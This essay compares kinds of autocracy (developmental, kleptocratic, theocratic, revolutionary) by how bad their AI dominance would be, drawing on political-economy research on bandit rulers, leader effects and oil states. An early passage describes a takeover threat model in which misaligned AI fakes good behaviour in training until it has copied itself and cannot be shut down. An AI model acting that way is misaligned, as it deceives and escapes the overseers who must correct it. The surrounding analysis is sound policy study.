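# Differences Among Autocracies in the Expected Value of Their AI Dominance

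## What is being compared, and the kinds of autocracy

An autocracy, also called a dictatorship or authoritarian regime, is a state whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Autocracies have governed most people for most of recorded history, and they vary widely in form, from rule by a royal court to rule by a communist party.

Debates about artificial intelligence have added a reason to study how autocracies differ. AI strategy often depends on comparing two bad futures. In one, an autocracy controls AI systems that do what it wants, and nobody outside is strong enough to resist. In the other, humans have lost control to AI systems whose aims nobody intended. A democracy has more reason to race ahead with AI, and accept some risk of losing control of it, if it thinks the autocratic future is worse, and more reason to slow down if it thinks losing control to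 AI is worse.

Most versions of the comparison don't specify the kind of autocracy, but how good or bad an autocratic future would be depends on it. A government intent on economic growth would use the same AI systems very differently from one intent on punishing unbelievers.

### The two futures

AI dominance means a lead in advanced AI so large that other states and groups cannot effectively resist the decisions of whoever holds it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe how one country might gain such a lead. If AI systems can do the work of human researchers, growth may keep accelerating, which would widen a small head start. In their toy model, an economy has size e^(t^n) at time t, with n greater than 1, and the leader is a fixed time c ahead on the same curve. The leader's economy is then e^((t+c)^n − t^n) times the size of the rival's,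 a ratio that rises with time. With n = 2 and c = 1, it is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2. Whether real growth would follow such a curve is an open question, but the leader in this model could be an autocracy as well as a democracy.

Dominance is useful to a government only if the AI does what the government wants. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, defines an AI as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, which people now usually call intent alignment. The definition concerns motive rather than competence, so an assistant who buys apples because he wrongly believes his employer likes them is still aligned with her. It also doesn't require the employer to want anything good.

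On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described alignment as AI trying to do what "we" want, and gave as the stereotypical failure an AI that wants paperclips when humanity wants to flourish. In an autocracy, the AI's operator is a ruler or a committee, and an AI perfectly aligned with that operator may work against what nearly everyone else wants. Althaus and colleagues use Stalin as an example in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, arguing that an AI that faithfully served him would probably not have built a utopia.

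A misaligned AI takeover has no such operator. AI systems with aims nobody intended take control from humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that systems cleverer than humans, with goals of their own, may prefer a world in which they are fully in charge, and may fake good behaviour in training until they have made many copies of themselves and nobody can shut them down. People disagree widely about how bad the result would be, partly because nobody knows what goals such systems would have.

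Either future might be locked in, meaning that its institutions or values become so secure that they persist for a very long time. The broadest definition collected in *What is lock-in* is Stafforini and Vandermerwe's, under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Riedel uses the term more narrowly, for a world in which one artificial general intelligence is the highest decision-maker and its values never change. The broad definition suits autocracies better because it is based on probability, so a regime can be locked in even if a revolt remains possible, provided the revolt is very unlikely.

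Past dictators could not get close to this because they needed other people to run the ministries and put down uprisings, and those people could desert them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI loyal to the dictator could do both jobs. A regime could store a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so that each generation would be as loyal as the last.

Since nobody knows which future will come, the comparison has to be between expected values. An expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For a future under autocratic AI dominance this gives

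V = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where each v is the value of the future under one kind of autocracy, and each p is the probability that, if some autocracy gains AI dominance, it is of that kind. Take invented numbers, on a scale where misaligned AI takeover scores 0. Suppose a mild autocracy would produce a future worth 40 and a vicious one a future worth −200. If the vicious kind has a 10% share of the probability, the average is 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 200 = 16, and autocracy looks better than misaligned AI. If its share is 20%, the average is 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 200 = −8, and autocracy looks worse. Two people could agree on the value of every outcome and still disagree about the comparison, because they disagree about which autocracies are likely to win.

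### Sorting by who can restrain the leader

Brooker complains in *Non Democratic Regimes* that "authoritarian" covers too much. It might include tribal chiefs and medieval monarchs, and a theory of all these cases tends to be either banal or incoherent. Political scientists have mostly responded by asking who inside the regime can stop the leader.

The best-known scheme of this sort originated in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes 1999), which separated rule by a dominant party, rule by the military as an institution, and personalist rule, in which neither a strong party nor a unified army constrains the dictator. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) extended the scheme to all autocracies in countries of more than a million people between 1946 and 2010. It counted 280 regimes and added monarchies, some rarer forms and hybrids to the original categories.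 It classifies regimes by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security services.

Official titles are a poor guide to what kind of autocracy a country has. A general may rule on behalf of his fellow officers or without answering to them, and Geddes and colleagues count only the former as military rule. Their criteria include who controls the security apparatus and whether the dictator has had other officers killed or jailed. A rival dataset by Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland classifies a regime as military if the dictator has ever served in the armed forces. That rule is easier to apply, but it puts a dictator who has killed his rivals in the same category as a general whose colleagues can vote him out.

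In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks (2012) had the narrower aim of explaining which dictatorships start military conflicts. Her typology, as she developed it in her 2014 book *Dictators at War and Peace*, classifies regimes by whether insiders can remove the leader and whether the people who hold power are civilians or soldiers.

| | Insiders can remove the leader | Nobody can reliably remove the leader |
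|---|---|---|
| **Civilian** | Machine: the Soviet Union under Khrushchev, North Vietnam | Boss: the Soviet Union under Stalin, Iraq under Saddam Hussein |
| **Military** | Junta: Argentina in the early 1980s | Strongman: Zaire under Mobutu |

All the examples except Zaire come from the case studies in Weeks's book. Zaire's Mobutu fits the definition of a strongman because he was an army officer whom no one could overrule. The Soviet Union appears twice because it changed type, under the same party, when Stalin died and his successors had to answer to one another.

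Reviewers of the book found gaps in the scheme. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016), Downes objects that it has no place for a civilian leader who answers to soldiers. His examples are Wilhelmine Germany, Egypt under Nasser and Imperial Japan, the last of which Weeks treats as a junta. Such a leader may lose power for being too cautious, the reverse of the pressure Weeks expects in a machine. Another reviewer, Weisiger, points out that the Persian Gulf monarchies fit none of the categories well. He also suggests that something outside the theory, such as communist ideology, may explain her results. If so, groupings based only on restraint could reflect differences in what regimes want.

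### Sorting by what the regime is for

A leader whom nobody can stop might want almost anything, and the same goes for a committee. Four purposes recur often enough to need names:

- A **developmental autocracy** seeks growth and state capacity, and changes its policies when they fail.
- A **kleptocracy** exists mainly to enrich the ruler and a small circle.
- In a **theocracy**, religious authorities or religious law have the final say.
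- A **revolutionary regime** has taken power by overthrowing the old order, and sets out to remake society by an ideology.

Classifying regimes by purpose is less precise than classifying them by restraint. A researcher can find out who commands the secret police, but has to infer a regime's purpose from its conduct, because rulers often misdescribe their purposes. The categories also overlap, since a theocracy may have come to power by revolution and a developmental state may be very corrupt.

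The comparison includes a regime's purpose because AI dominance could change how much that purpose affects outcomes. A ruler today gets only some of what he wants, since the rest depends on harvests, rival powers and officials who don't carry out orders. Althaus and colleagues argue that as technology matures, outcomes will depend less on such accidents and more on the terminal values of whoever holds power, meaning the things they want for their own sake. This prediction could fail if advanced technology brings large accidents of its own. But if it is even roughly right, purpose matters more for a regime with AI dominance than it has for any regime so far.

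The political scientist Juan Linz also distinguished authoritarian from totalitarian rule by how far the regime reaches into people's lives. As Althaus and colleagues summarise it, an authoritarian regime concentrates power in one leader or party but tolerates some private autonomy. A totalitarian regime adds complete ideological control and mass mobilisation, and leaves almost no private life; Stalin's Soviet Union and wartime Nazi Germany are the usual examples. They treat this as a continuum on which most authoritarian regimes never reach the totalitarian end. Totalitarian rule suits a revolutionary purpose because remaking society requires control over private life, whereas a kleptocrat who is getting his money has little reason to care what his subjects believe.

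### Four regimes on both maps

China's classification changed at different times under the two sortings. Nobody could reliably remove Mao, and Weeks lists him with Stalin and Hitler in an interview with On Wisconsin, her university's alumni magazine. His purpose was revolutionary, and his rule was close to the totalitarian end of Linz's spectrum. Mao died in 1976, and according to Reiter, Weeks generally classes the country as a machine from then on. Its purpose changed in December 1978, when the party leadership around Deng Xiaoping turned from class struggle to economic growth. Yet by the test of Geddes and colleagues, the regime arguably did not change at all, because its leaders came from the top of the Communist Party throughout. It is less clear whether China is still a machine. Xi Jinping had the presidential term limit abolished in 2018, and it is hard to tell from outside whether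 his colleagues could remove him.

Mobutu Sese Seko took power in the Congo in 1965, renamed it Zaire and ruled until 1997. His regime was personalist and kleptocratic, though Zaire was formally a party state. The Popular Movement of the Revolution was the only legal party, and every citizen belonged to it by law. But Mobutu promoted and removed its officials, and a great deal of the state's money went to him and the people around him.

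Iran has had two autocracies in a row, which Geddes and colleagues use to illustrate their definition of a regime. Until 1979 the Shah decided policy with a few advisers he chose himself. Then a revolution brought in a new elite of clerics and Revolutionary Guard commanders under a Supreme Leader. The Islamic Republic is both a theocracy and a revolutionary regime when classified by purpose, but its classification by restraint is less certain. A press notice of Weeks's book, UW–Madison's *The one book that Obama needs to read right now*, gives China and Iran as examples of autocracies with powerful civilian audiences, while Reiter says only that one might view Iran as a machine. Given how powerful the Guards are, it may belong in the category that Downes found missing. If Iran is a machine, it is in the same category as post-Mao China, although the two governments want very different things.

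The Khmer Rouge, who captured Cambodia in 1975 and renamed it Democratic Kampuchea, were extreme revolutionaries who emptied the cities and abolished money. They had a slogan, which Althaus and colleagues quote, that Angkar ("the organization") could not make mistakes. Like post-Mao China, Kampuchea had a communist party with a leading committee, but Pol Pot purged so many senior members that the committee probably did not constrain him. Vietnam invaded, drove the Khmer Rouge from the capital in January 1979, and installed another communist one-party state, whose aims were much more ordinary.

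Successions like those in Iran and Cambodia are common. Geddes and colleagues found that more than half of the autocratic regimes that broke down between 1946 and 2010 gave way to another autocracy, although democracy became a more frequent outcome towards the end of the period. So a country's regime type today is an imperfect guide to its type when it gains AI dominance.

AI could itself cause such a change. Members of a party machine can remove their leader because officers and police will obey them rather than him. If AI systems take over the work of the officers and police and obey only the leader, the members lose that power. In Christiano's terms, much depends on whether the operator is the committee or the leader. A party machine could win AI dominance and soon afterwards become a boss regime, while keeping the same party and flag.

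### Lock-in, expansion and cruelty

Three risks account for most of the difference between a tolerable autocracy with AI dominance and a terrible one. Lock-in is the risk that the regime's rule, values and mistakes become permanent. Expansion is the risk that it uses or threatens force to bring foreign peoples under its control. Dominance would give a regime the means to do this, but regimes differ in how much they want to. Cruelty is the risk that the regime kills and tortures on a large scale, either as a method of rule or because the rulers believe their victims deserve it.

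These do not always occur together. A kleptocracy might entrench itself permanently and take no interest in how foreigners live. Democratic Kampuchea was extremely cruel but lasted less than four years, so it locked in nothing. A stronger neighbour invaded and overthrew it, but a regime with AI dominance would have no stronger neighbour.

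## Rulers who build and rulers who loot

Some autocrats spend much of what they collect on roads, schools and public order, and others send it to foreign bank accounts. Economists usually explain the difference by assuming that both kinds are greedy and asking when a ruler gains more by building up his country than by stripping it.

### The stationary bandit

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Olson (1993) got his answer from reading about the Chinese warlords of the 1920s. One of them, Feng Yuxiang, taxed heavily but used his army to suppress bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

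A roving bandit takes all he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect this produce very little, so there is little to steal. If a bandit instead seizes a territory, keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share of what people produce, his subjects have a reason to work and save, since they keep the rest. He also has a reason to protect them, because he loses income when somebody robs or kills them. He even profits from digging a canal if it raises production by enough.

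He will also tax as much as he can. Higher tax rates bring in more revenue up to a point, after which people work and invest so much less that revenue falls. A selfish ruler chooses the rate that brings in the most, and this rate fixes his share of any future growth. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, call this an "encompassing" stake in the country. If he takes a share t of output and spends G on public goods such as roads and courts, he is left with

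tY(G) − G

where Y(G) is the output that this spending makes possible. He goes on spending until one more unit brings him exactly one more unit of tax, which happens when that unit raises output by 1/t. If t = 1/2, he stops when the last unit raises output by two. The country as a whole would gain from further spending until the last unit raised output by only one.

Suppose, for example, that output is 40√G when the tax rate is one half. An extra unit of spending then raises output by 20/√G, which is 2 when G = 100. Output is 400, of which the ruler collects 200, spends 100 and keeps 100, and his subjects keep the other 200. If he spent 400, output would be 800 and his subjects would keep 400, but he would have no revenue left. So he spends a quarter of what would be best for the country, which is still much better for it than being ruled by roving bandits, who build nothing.

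His stake in the economy limits his taxes in the same way. With t = 1/2, he stops raising them when the last unit he collects shrinks the economy by two units, because he bears half of that loss. A ruling group that also earns market income loses more from high taxes, and McGuire and Olson prove that a democratic majority with such income will always take less than an autocrat. By the same logic, a party whose members earn much of the country's income should loot less than a dictator who lives on taxes alone.

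All of this assumes that the ruler's income depends on his subjects' work and that he expects to be around to collect it.

### Short horizons and divided opponents

Suppose a factory is worth 100 and pays 10 a year in tax. If we ignore interest, a ruler who expects to last twenty years will collect 200 by leaving it alone, but one who expects to last five years will collect only 50, so he does better to seize it. In Olson's limiting case, a ruler with no reason to care about the future goes back to being a roving bandit.

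A ruler who intends to stay must still convince investors that he won't confiscate their assets. He can promise never to do so, but no court can hold him to it, since he would not be an absolute ruler if one could. Succession raises the same difficulty, because anyone strong enough to guarantee who rules next is also strong enough to remove the present ruler. Olson concluded that fast growth under a dictator lasts for one or two reigns at most, and that hereditary succession, despite its faults, can help by giving a king a reason to care about what happens after his death.

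Gilli and Li (2021) cite evidence from Papaioannou and Van Zanden that dictators who stay in power for a long time find it harder to carry out sound policies, while their countries' institutions deteriorate. This doesn't refute Olson's theory that secure rulers loot less, because the theory concerns the years a ruler expects to have left, and an old dictator may not expect many. But it is a bad sign for a regime that AI might keep in power much longer than any dictator has lasted.

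Fear of rivals can also make a ruler neglect his country, even if he plans for the long term, because a policy that makes people richer may also strengthen his opponents. *Making Autocracy Work* (Besley and Kudamatsu 2007) describes a model by Acemoglu and Robinson in which rulers adopt good policies when they are very secure or when they face such strong competition that they need results. Rulers in between block development because it could remove them from power. If this is right, making a moderately insecure dictator somewhat safer may or may not improve his policies, depending on how secure he already is.

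A ruler can impoverish nearly everyone and still stay in power for decades. Mobutu ruled Zaire for 32 years, though most Zaireans would have gained from his removal. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier's 2004 model of kleptocracy attributes this to divide-and-rule. In the model, several groups must cooperate to remove the ruler, but he can punish whichever group moves first and pay the others to stay loyal.

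In a simple example, two regions, north and south, each produce 100 a year and lose 60 of it to the ruler. They can depose him only by acting together, and each would then keep its whole 100. If the north proposes a revolt, the ruler raises the north's tax to 90, lets the south off its tax for the year, and gives it 20 of the north's money. The south then gets 120 this year, compared with 100 if it joins the revolt. Next year it will be back to 40, so the offer works only on people who are desperate or short-sighted, unless the ruler has other money to add to it. The north expects this and never proposes a revolt, so both regions go on paying 60 and the ruler never has to pay the bribe.

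The model therefore predicts that minerals and foreign aid will help kleptocrats to survive by funding larger bribes. Zaire had plenty of both. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) reports that Mobutu built up a fortune of around $5 billion, partly by diverting foreign loans and aid. His relatives took $71 million from the national bank in 1977 alone. He jailed people at will, often on corruption charges. Inflation reached 7,000% a year, and income per head fell by more than half.

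### Insiders who can remove a bad ruler

Mobutu's subjects could not coordinate against him, but in some autocracies a small group of insiders can coordinate against the ruler. Besley and Kudamatsu, borrowing a term from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, call this group the selectorate. In their model, autocracy works well when the selectorate will remove a leader who performs badly, which depends on whether its members would keep their own positions after he fell. If his fall might let a rival group take over, they will tolerate almost any failure on his part.

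They offer two pieces of evidence. Successful autocracies changed leaders more often than unsuccessful ones, and when a leader of a successful autocracy died of natural causes, the insiders seem to have been able to name a successor without losing power. Besley and Kudamatsu also identified the selectorates in particular successful regimes, but that is weaker support, because it is easy to credit a boom to a wise group of insiders once you know the boom happened.

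A regime whose selectorate has a secure hold on power is close to what Weeks calls a machine. Her boss and strongman regimes have no such selectorate. So who can restrain the leader, which Weeks uses to explain wars, also bears on whether he builds or loots. If the leading members of China's Communist Party can no longer remove Xi Jinping, the growth of earlier decades is weaker evidence of how China would be governed from now on.

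Insiders may also enrich themselves at everyone else's expense. Rizio and Skali describe another model of Acemoglu's, in which the major owners of capital hold power and keep new competitors out. This does little harm at first, because the owners are among the most productive people in the country. But the best opportunities gradually move to other people and other industries, and the economy falls behind. A ruling group whose power AI had made permanent could keep competitors out forever.

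### How much the ruler matters

A leader's effect on growth is hard to measure because growth also affects who leads. Booms make coups less likely, so a ruler may last because the economy is growing. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of such deaths is more or less unrelated to the economy. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before and after, and tested whether the change was larger than usual for that country.

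A leader one standard deviation better than average adds an estimated 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. For autocrats alone the figure is 2.1 points, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. Nor did the deaths of autocrats whose countries had political parties, so the result comes from rulers with few institutions around them. These subsamples are small, but the pattern is what one would expect if parties limit both the good and the harm a leader can do.

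China is among the most striking cases, with average growth of 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. In Mozambique, output shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died. Across all 57 deaths, though, the average change in growth was almost zero, because the countries that lost good leaders offset those that lost bad ones. The study shows that leaders' effects on growth vary widely, but not whether dictators are good for growth on balance.

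Besley and Kudamatsu found a similarly wide spread in growth among whole regimes. Of the regimes that lasted at least five years, the autocracies included more very fast growers and more very slow ones than the democracies did.

Rizio and Skali looked for individual good and bad dictators in data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. They credited each leader with all the growth under him, then counted how many autocrats had growth significantly above or below the world average. Chance alone should put 2.5% of autocrats in each group. They found 3.3% significantly above the average, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and 6.8% significantly below it, which is far more than chance would produce. Of 661 autocrats, about 22 were in the good group and 45 in the bad group, compared with about 17 expected in each by chance.

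Rizio and Skali also compared growth before and after these rulers took power. Growth in the successful autocrats' first five or ten years was no higher than before, so they seem to have inherited their booms. Growth under the unsuccessful ones fell significantly after they took over. There were still more unsuccessful autocrats than chance predicts when each ruler's last two years were left out, so looting by rulers who knew their time was short doesn't explain the result.

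This is hard to reconcile with the idea that autocracy produces many brilliant successes as well as disasters. Rizio and Skali found slightly fewer autocrats than expected among the fifth of leaders with the fastest growth, and far more than expected among the fifth with the slowest. Part of the disagreement may arise because they count leaders rather than regimes, over 150 years, and define autocracy broadly enough to include partly democratic states. Among the most fully autocratic states, the share of good rulers rises to 4.7%, though the evidence that this exceeds chance is weak.

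### Lucky dictators

Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, argues that the category of the benevolent autocrat is a mistake. Many of the fastest-growing countries had dictators, but so did most of the slowest-growing ones, which people overlook when they credit dictators for growth. *Solving the mystery of the benevolent autocrat*, a blog post from his institute, NYU DRI, calls this selection bias and pairs Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew with Jean-Bédel Bokassa, who spent an estimated $30 million of state money on his coronation as Emperor of Central Africa.

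A wide spread of growth rates also doesn't show that rulers cause it. Easterly notes that autocratic systems may differ more than their leaders do, or that democracies may be better at absorbing outside shocks. His main evidence is that growth varies far more within a single leader's term than between leaders. If a ruler's quality drove growth, growth should be steadier during his term.

Luck alone could produce large differences in growth between autocrats. Annual growth in Jones and Olken's countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and the average autocrat in Rizio and Skali's data ruled for about nine years. If each year's luck is independent, averaging over nine years leaves a standard deviation of 6/√9 = 2 points, about as large as the 2.1 points that Jones and Olken attribute to the quality of autocrats. So when a country grows 4 points faster than normal under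 a dictator, our best guess should be that he contributed about half of the extra growth. Even if leaders made no difference, the luckiest of 600 dictators would have presided over nine years of growth about 6 points above normal, and people would credit him for it.

Easterly and Pennings, in *Shrinking dictators*, reach a similar conclusion using a method developed for assessing schoolteachers. They find that the average growth rate during a leader's tenure is very weak evidence of his contribution. In *Leader Value Added* (2020), they estimated the contribution of every national leader since 1950 and found few that were statistically significant.

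This is compatible with Jones and Olken, because leaders can matter a good deal as a group even when the data on any one of them are too noisy to show whether he was good. But it makes a ruler's reputation for economic wisdom weak evidence of how a future AI-dominant autocracy would behave. Whether insiders could remove him is probably a better guide.

### When nobody can remove the ruler

All of this evidence comes from rulers who could lose power. No ruler has ever been completely secure, so any claim about what rulers would do if AI gave them that security is conjecture.

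One optimistic argument about kleptocrats is that a person can consume only so much. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a want resource-satiable if a limited amount of resources can satisfy it almost completely, and a taste for palaces may fit this definition. Suppose a ruler wants to spend $5 billion a year on himself and his family. In a $20 billion economy, he takes a quarter of the total. If AI expands the economy to $20 trillion, he takes one part in 4,000 and has no selfish use for the rest. He might leave it idle or let other people have it. He would also have less reason to keep his subjects poor and divided, because he would no longer depend on playing one group off against another.

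Olson thought rulers' appetites were much larger than this. Versailles and the Taj Mahal were expensive, he wrote, but the main costs of autocrats come from their desire for military power, international prestige and larger domains. The Soviet Union's dictators spent a large proportion of its output on these aims. Some of these desires have no limit, since a ruler who wants to be more admired than anyone else in history can always build a bigger monument. So the argument from satiation works only for rulers who want comfort, and someone who wanted only comfort might not have fought for power.

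A satiable kleptocrat can still be dangerous to live under. Bokassa had schoolchildren arrested and killed for protesting a requirement to buy uniforms from his wife's company. The money at stake was tiny compared with what he controlled. Even if a secure kleptocrat needed only one part in 4,000 of the world's output, people would get the rest only with his permission, and he could withdraw that permission over something equally trivial.

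The opposite worry applies to developmental autocrats, who may have raised living standards because it kept them in power and may stop once it no longer does. Rizio and Skali say that growth data cannot distinguish a ruler who wants his people to prosper from one who needs them to. They cite a model by De Luca, Litina and Sekeris in which a dictator who owns a large part of the economy promotes growth for his own profit, and the elite backs him because it profits too. In Besley and Kudamatsu's model, the dictator promotes growth to avoid being removed from power. Complete security would eliminate that motive. The profit motive would remain, but only as long as healthy and educated subjects made his property more valuable.

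Some people who write about a possible Chinese lead in AI suggest that a government with nothing to fear from protest would allow more of it, but China's recent history gives this little support. The idea has some logic, since a good deal of repression is defensive. Yet decades of growth gave the party far more resources, and, as Egorov and Sonin (2024) note, the hope that prosperity would bring democracy has largely faded as the government tightened its grip. One could reply that the party never felt secure enough to relax.

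If both conjectures are right, AI dominance would make kleptocrats somewhat better and developmental autocrats somewhat worse, and the gap between them would be smaller than their records suggest. To learn how much smaller, we would need to find rulers who kept investing in their people when nothing forced them to. Even Lee Kuan Yew, the obvious candidate, had good reasons to make Singapore rich whether or not he cared about Singaporeans, because he had to win elections, however lopsided, and governed a small city with much larger neighbours.

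## When a regime does not need its citizens' work

Rulers funded by oil come closer than Lee did to not needing their people. A few thousand workers, many of them foreigners, can pump enough oil to fund a government, and the ruler gets the money whether or not the rest of the population is educated. If rulers treat people well mainly because they need their work, we should expect rulers of oil states to stop treating them well.

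The idea that a state's need for its citizens protects them is older than the debate about AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws on Charles Tilly's argument that European states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens. States wanted skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers, so they built schools and extended political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police, and those people can refuse orders.

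Needing people's work doesn't always have this effect, though. Slave owners needed slaves, and the Khmer Rouge needed people to grow rice but killed them anyway. A worker has bargaining power only if he can refuse to work and the ruler would find it hard to force or replace him.

### How oil money could free a ruler

Economists use "rent" for income far above the cost of producing it. If a barrel of oil costs $15 to pump and sells for $75, the other $60 is rent. Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran in 1970, gave the term "rentier state" its present meaning of a state that receives substantial rents from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi, who edited a 1987 book on the subject with Giacomo Luciani, added two conditions. The government must receive the rent directly, and only a few people can be involved in producing it, while most people just share it out or spend it.

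Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, collected the ways in which such income might keep an autocrat in power:

- **Low taxes.** Kings in early modern England and France had to bargain with their subjects for revenue. A ruler who doesn't tax people gives them less reason to demand a say.
- **Patronage.** Oil pays for jobs and subsidies, which people may not want to risk by opposing the government.
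- **Paid repression.** It also pays for soldiers and police to deal with those who oppose it anyway.

The bandit model from the previous section shows that low taxes matter more here than the oil money itself. A ruler with oil rents R is left with

R + tY(G) − G

Oil revenue, R, does not depend on how much the ruler spends on roads and schools, so a purely greedy ruler should build as many as before and also keep the oil money. He builds fewer if he decides that taxing people is more trouble than it is worth. Suppose he cuts the tax rate from a half to a tenth and, for simplicity, the formula for output is still 40√G. An extra unit of spending must now raise output by ten units to pay for itself, so he cuts his spending from 100 to 4.

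Advanced AI could have the same result for a different reason. If machines do nearly every job better than people, educating people adds almost nothing to output, so even a ruler who taxes heavily has no financial reason to educate them.

### Does oil hinder democracy?

Ross tested the theory with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He gave each country a democracy score from 0 to 10 and predicted it from the country's oil exports five years earlier, as a share of its economy. He held constant its income, its earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil dependence as high as Kuwait's or Nigeria's lowered the score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many more people than mining does.

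His evidence for the mechanisms was weaker. If oil worked mainly through low taxes, its estimated effect should have shrunk much more than the 17% it fell when he controlled for taxes. Controlling for government spending reduced the effect by 7%, and controlling for military spending reduced it by 6%. Oil wealth was not clearly linked to the number of soldiers.

Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in many ways besides oil, and some of those differences could explain why it is not a democracy. One remedy is a fixed-effects model, which essentially compares each country with itself at other times. Ross mentioned in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant when he used one.

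Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, based their case on comparisons of this kind, with data going back to 1800. For 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they tested whether each became less democratic as its resource income rose. They saw that pattern in eight countries, the opposite in 19, and nothing conclusive in the other 26. Their statistical models, the largest of which covered 163 countries, showed no sign that resources harm democracy.

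Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that most of those two centuries have little bearing on the theory. No country produced much oil before 1918, and for decades afterwards a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them. By one estimate, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Rentier theory is about money that governments receive, so its predictions should hold only from about then.

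The data fit this account fairly well. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so more than twice as often as countries with it. Andersen and Ross also point out that you can't measure the effect of oil by looking only at countries that have it. Oil producers became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries changed much more.

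The size of the effect depends heavily on the year it is assumed to have begun. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the assumed start is 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is 1984. Andersen and Ross concede that they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* also notes a contrary finding by the political scientist Thad Dunning, that dictatorships in Latin America were more likely to democratise if they had oil. On balance, oil money controlled by the government probably helps autocrats to survive, but the effect is modest and doesn't appear everywhere.

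A ruler who never holds a fair election may still treat people decently, so a regime's survival is only part of what matters. In *A political economy of human rights*, DeMeritt and Young (2013) argued that a government has less to lose from repression when it doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes, and found that governments with other sources of revenue were more likely to repress widely. Evidence on health and schooling is much more mixed.

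### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Both were very poor when Sultan Qaboos and Teodoro Obiang came to power in the 1970s. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares how the two countries developed under them. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109 over the same years, still worse than the average for sub-Saharan Africa. Obiang's small circle kept the oil money, and hardly any state existed outside the security services.

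Writers on AI sometimes omit this contrast. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI systems, claims that most citizens of the oil states Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman's mortality figures are hard to reconcile with that claim.

Eibl and Hertog think that oil rulers will usually be kleptocrats unless they feel threatened, because welfare costs money and educated citizens may organise. But a ruler may provide welfare if an organised movement with a chance of mass support tries to take over the central government. He can use schools and clinics to win over the movement's potential recruits, and oil lets him pay for these as well as an army. A ruler without oil may feel just as threatened but be unable to afford the welfare. Separatists don't have the same effect, because they want to leave the country and better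 schools in the rest of it won't satisfy them.

Qaboos faced such a movement in the southern region of Dhofar, where a revolt had by 1968 acquired Marxist leaders who wanted to overthrow monarchies throughout the Gulf. To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, Eibl and Hertog compared oil states that faced such threats with estimates of how those states would have developed without them. They based the estimates on oil states that did not face such threats. Over the 15 years after a threat began, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than it would have been, and inequality in health care and education fell. The results for primary schooling were mixed.

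If this is right, Omanis gained because they might have joined a revolution, and their value as workers had little to do with it.

### Kuwait, Qatar, the Emirates and Norway

Citizens of Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates receive free schooling and health care, help with housing, and often an undemanding government job. Their rulers faced leftist and Arab nationalist movements in the 1950s and 1960s, some with support from nearby republics, and fear of them may explain much of this generosity. But these countries differ from Equatorial Guinea in other ways.

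High resource rents per citizen allow a ruler to be generous but do not make him want to be. Qatar has only a few hundred thousand citizens and some of the world's largest gas reserves, so its emir can make all of them comfortable and remain extremely rich. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same rents per person, but their rulers were not equally generous.

Large ruling families might also make a government more generous. Gulf princes divide the main ministries among themselves, and they can sometimes replace an emir, as Qatar's crown prince did when he deposed his father in 1995. A family that expects to rule for generations also has the long horizon that Olson thought would restrain looting. But Obiang took power from his uncle and made his son vice-president, so family rule alone doesn't make a government generous.

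The effect of foreign protection is harder to assess. American forces led the coalition that restored Kuwait's rulers after Iraq invaded in 1990, and the United States has bases in all three countries. There is little sign that this protection has made Gulf rulers treat their people worse, as it should if good treatment depends on need, since a protected ruler has less need of his own people as soldiers. Obiang also had foreign help, including a Moroccan presidential guard, so protection may keep both generous and ungenerous rulers in power.

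Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption, when it struck oil in the late 1960s. Drago and Laine (2025), whose essay *The intelligence curse* applies rentier theory to AI, treat it as the great success among oil states. Norway's oil fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with already fairly strong democracies did not.

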